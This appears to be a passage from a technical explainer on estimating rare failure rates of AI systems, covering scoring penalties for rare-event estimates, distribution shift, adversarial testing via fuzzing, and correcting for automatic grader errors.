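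For rare failures, the score also has to reflect which mistakes matter. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a penalty for an estimate p when the true probability is q:

penalty = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from q to p.

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, a case where some older scores don't work. The exponent α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is about the same as for one ten times too high. At α = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is nearly five times that for the high one. A further weight of q^(α−2) makes the same relative error count about equally for common and rare events.

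In experiments on very small language models, which method did better depended on α. At α = 1.5, a new method with less bias beat an older one on two of three models and tied on the third. At α = 2, the older method won because it tended to overestimate. An evaluator deciding whether to release a system would probably prefer α = 2, but someone paying to investigate false alarms might not.

Even the "true" answers were uncertain. They came from about 4.3 billion random samples, and an event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in that many samples. The "true" answer for such an event therefore has a relative standard error of 48%.

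Computing any of these scores requires the true failure rate, which an evaluator of a new system doesn't know. The evaluator can try the design repeatedly on an older system with complete results and count how often the intervals contain that system's true failure rate. This would reveal the problem with a design like the one in the two-region example, but the new system may fail in different places, so the result may not carry over.

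### When the input distribution is wrong

The weights correct a sample to match the input distribution the evaluator assumed. Suppose region A made up 0.5% of last year's requests but makes up 1.5% now. Its contribution to the failure rate has tripled, but the estimate and its standard error haven't changed. A simple random sample of last year's requests would also miss this change.

If the evaluator has kept a failure-seeking sample's results separate for each region, they can recalculate the overall failure rate without running more tests, using each region's new share of requests or a range of plausible shares. This works only if the failure rate within each region has stayed the same and no new kinds of request have appeared. Li and colleagues extend their bound on unseen failures to tests from a different distribution, but the evaluator has to know how the two distributions differ.

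Attackers are a harder case because they look for failures on purpose. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests using a fuzzing campaign to estimate the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed. The estimate holds for attackers who have no more resources and no better fuzzer than the tester.

### When the grader is wrong

Grading errors matter most when true failures are few. Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of inputs, and an automatic grader marks 1% of good answers as failures and misses 10% of real failures. The observed failure rate is

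0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 1.09%,

which is eleven times the true rate. About 92% of the reported failures are false alarms.

An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the observed failure rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing the result by one minus the sum of the two error rates. But the correction is very sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 1% and the evaluator believes it is 0.9%, the corrected failure rate is 0.21%, twice the true rate.

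Weights make single grading errors more damaging. In the two-region example, about 100 tests come from the input distribution. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of good answers, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm among those tests, and each false alarm adds a full percentage point to the estimate. A false alarm looks exactly like a real hit in region B and is more likely to occur. A simple random sample of 1,000 tests would have about ten false alarms, each adding 0.1 percentage points. The average error is the same, but the failure-seeking estimate varies much more.

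Only a few failures have such large weights, so a person can check them all. But checking only the reported failures removes the false alarms and leaves the missed failures, which makes the estimate too low. The evaluator should also recheck a random sample of the passes. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of the passes are hidden failures requires rechecking about 3,000 of them without finding an error. Li and colleagues describe a version of their method in which a language model does part of the grading, which reduces the number of human labels needed and keeps the statistical guarantee.
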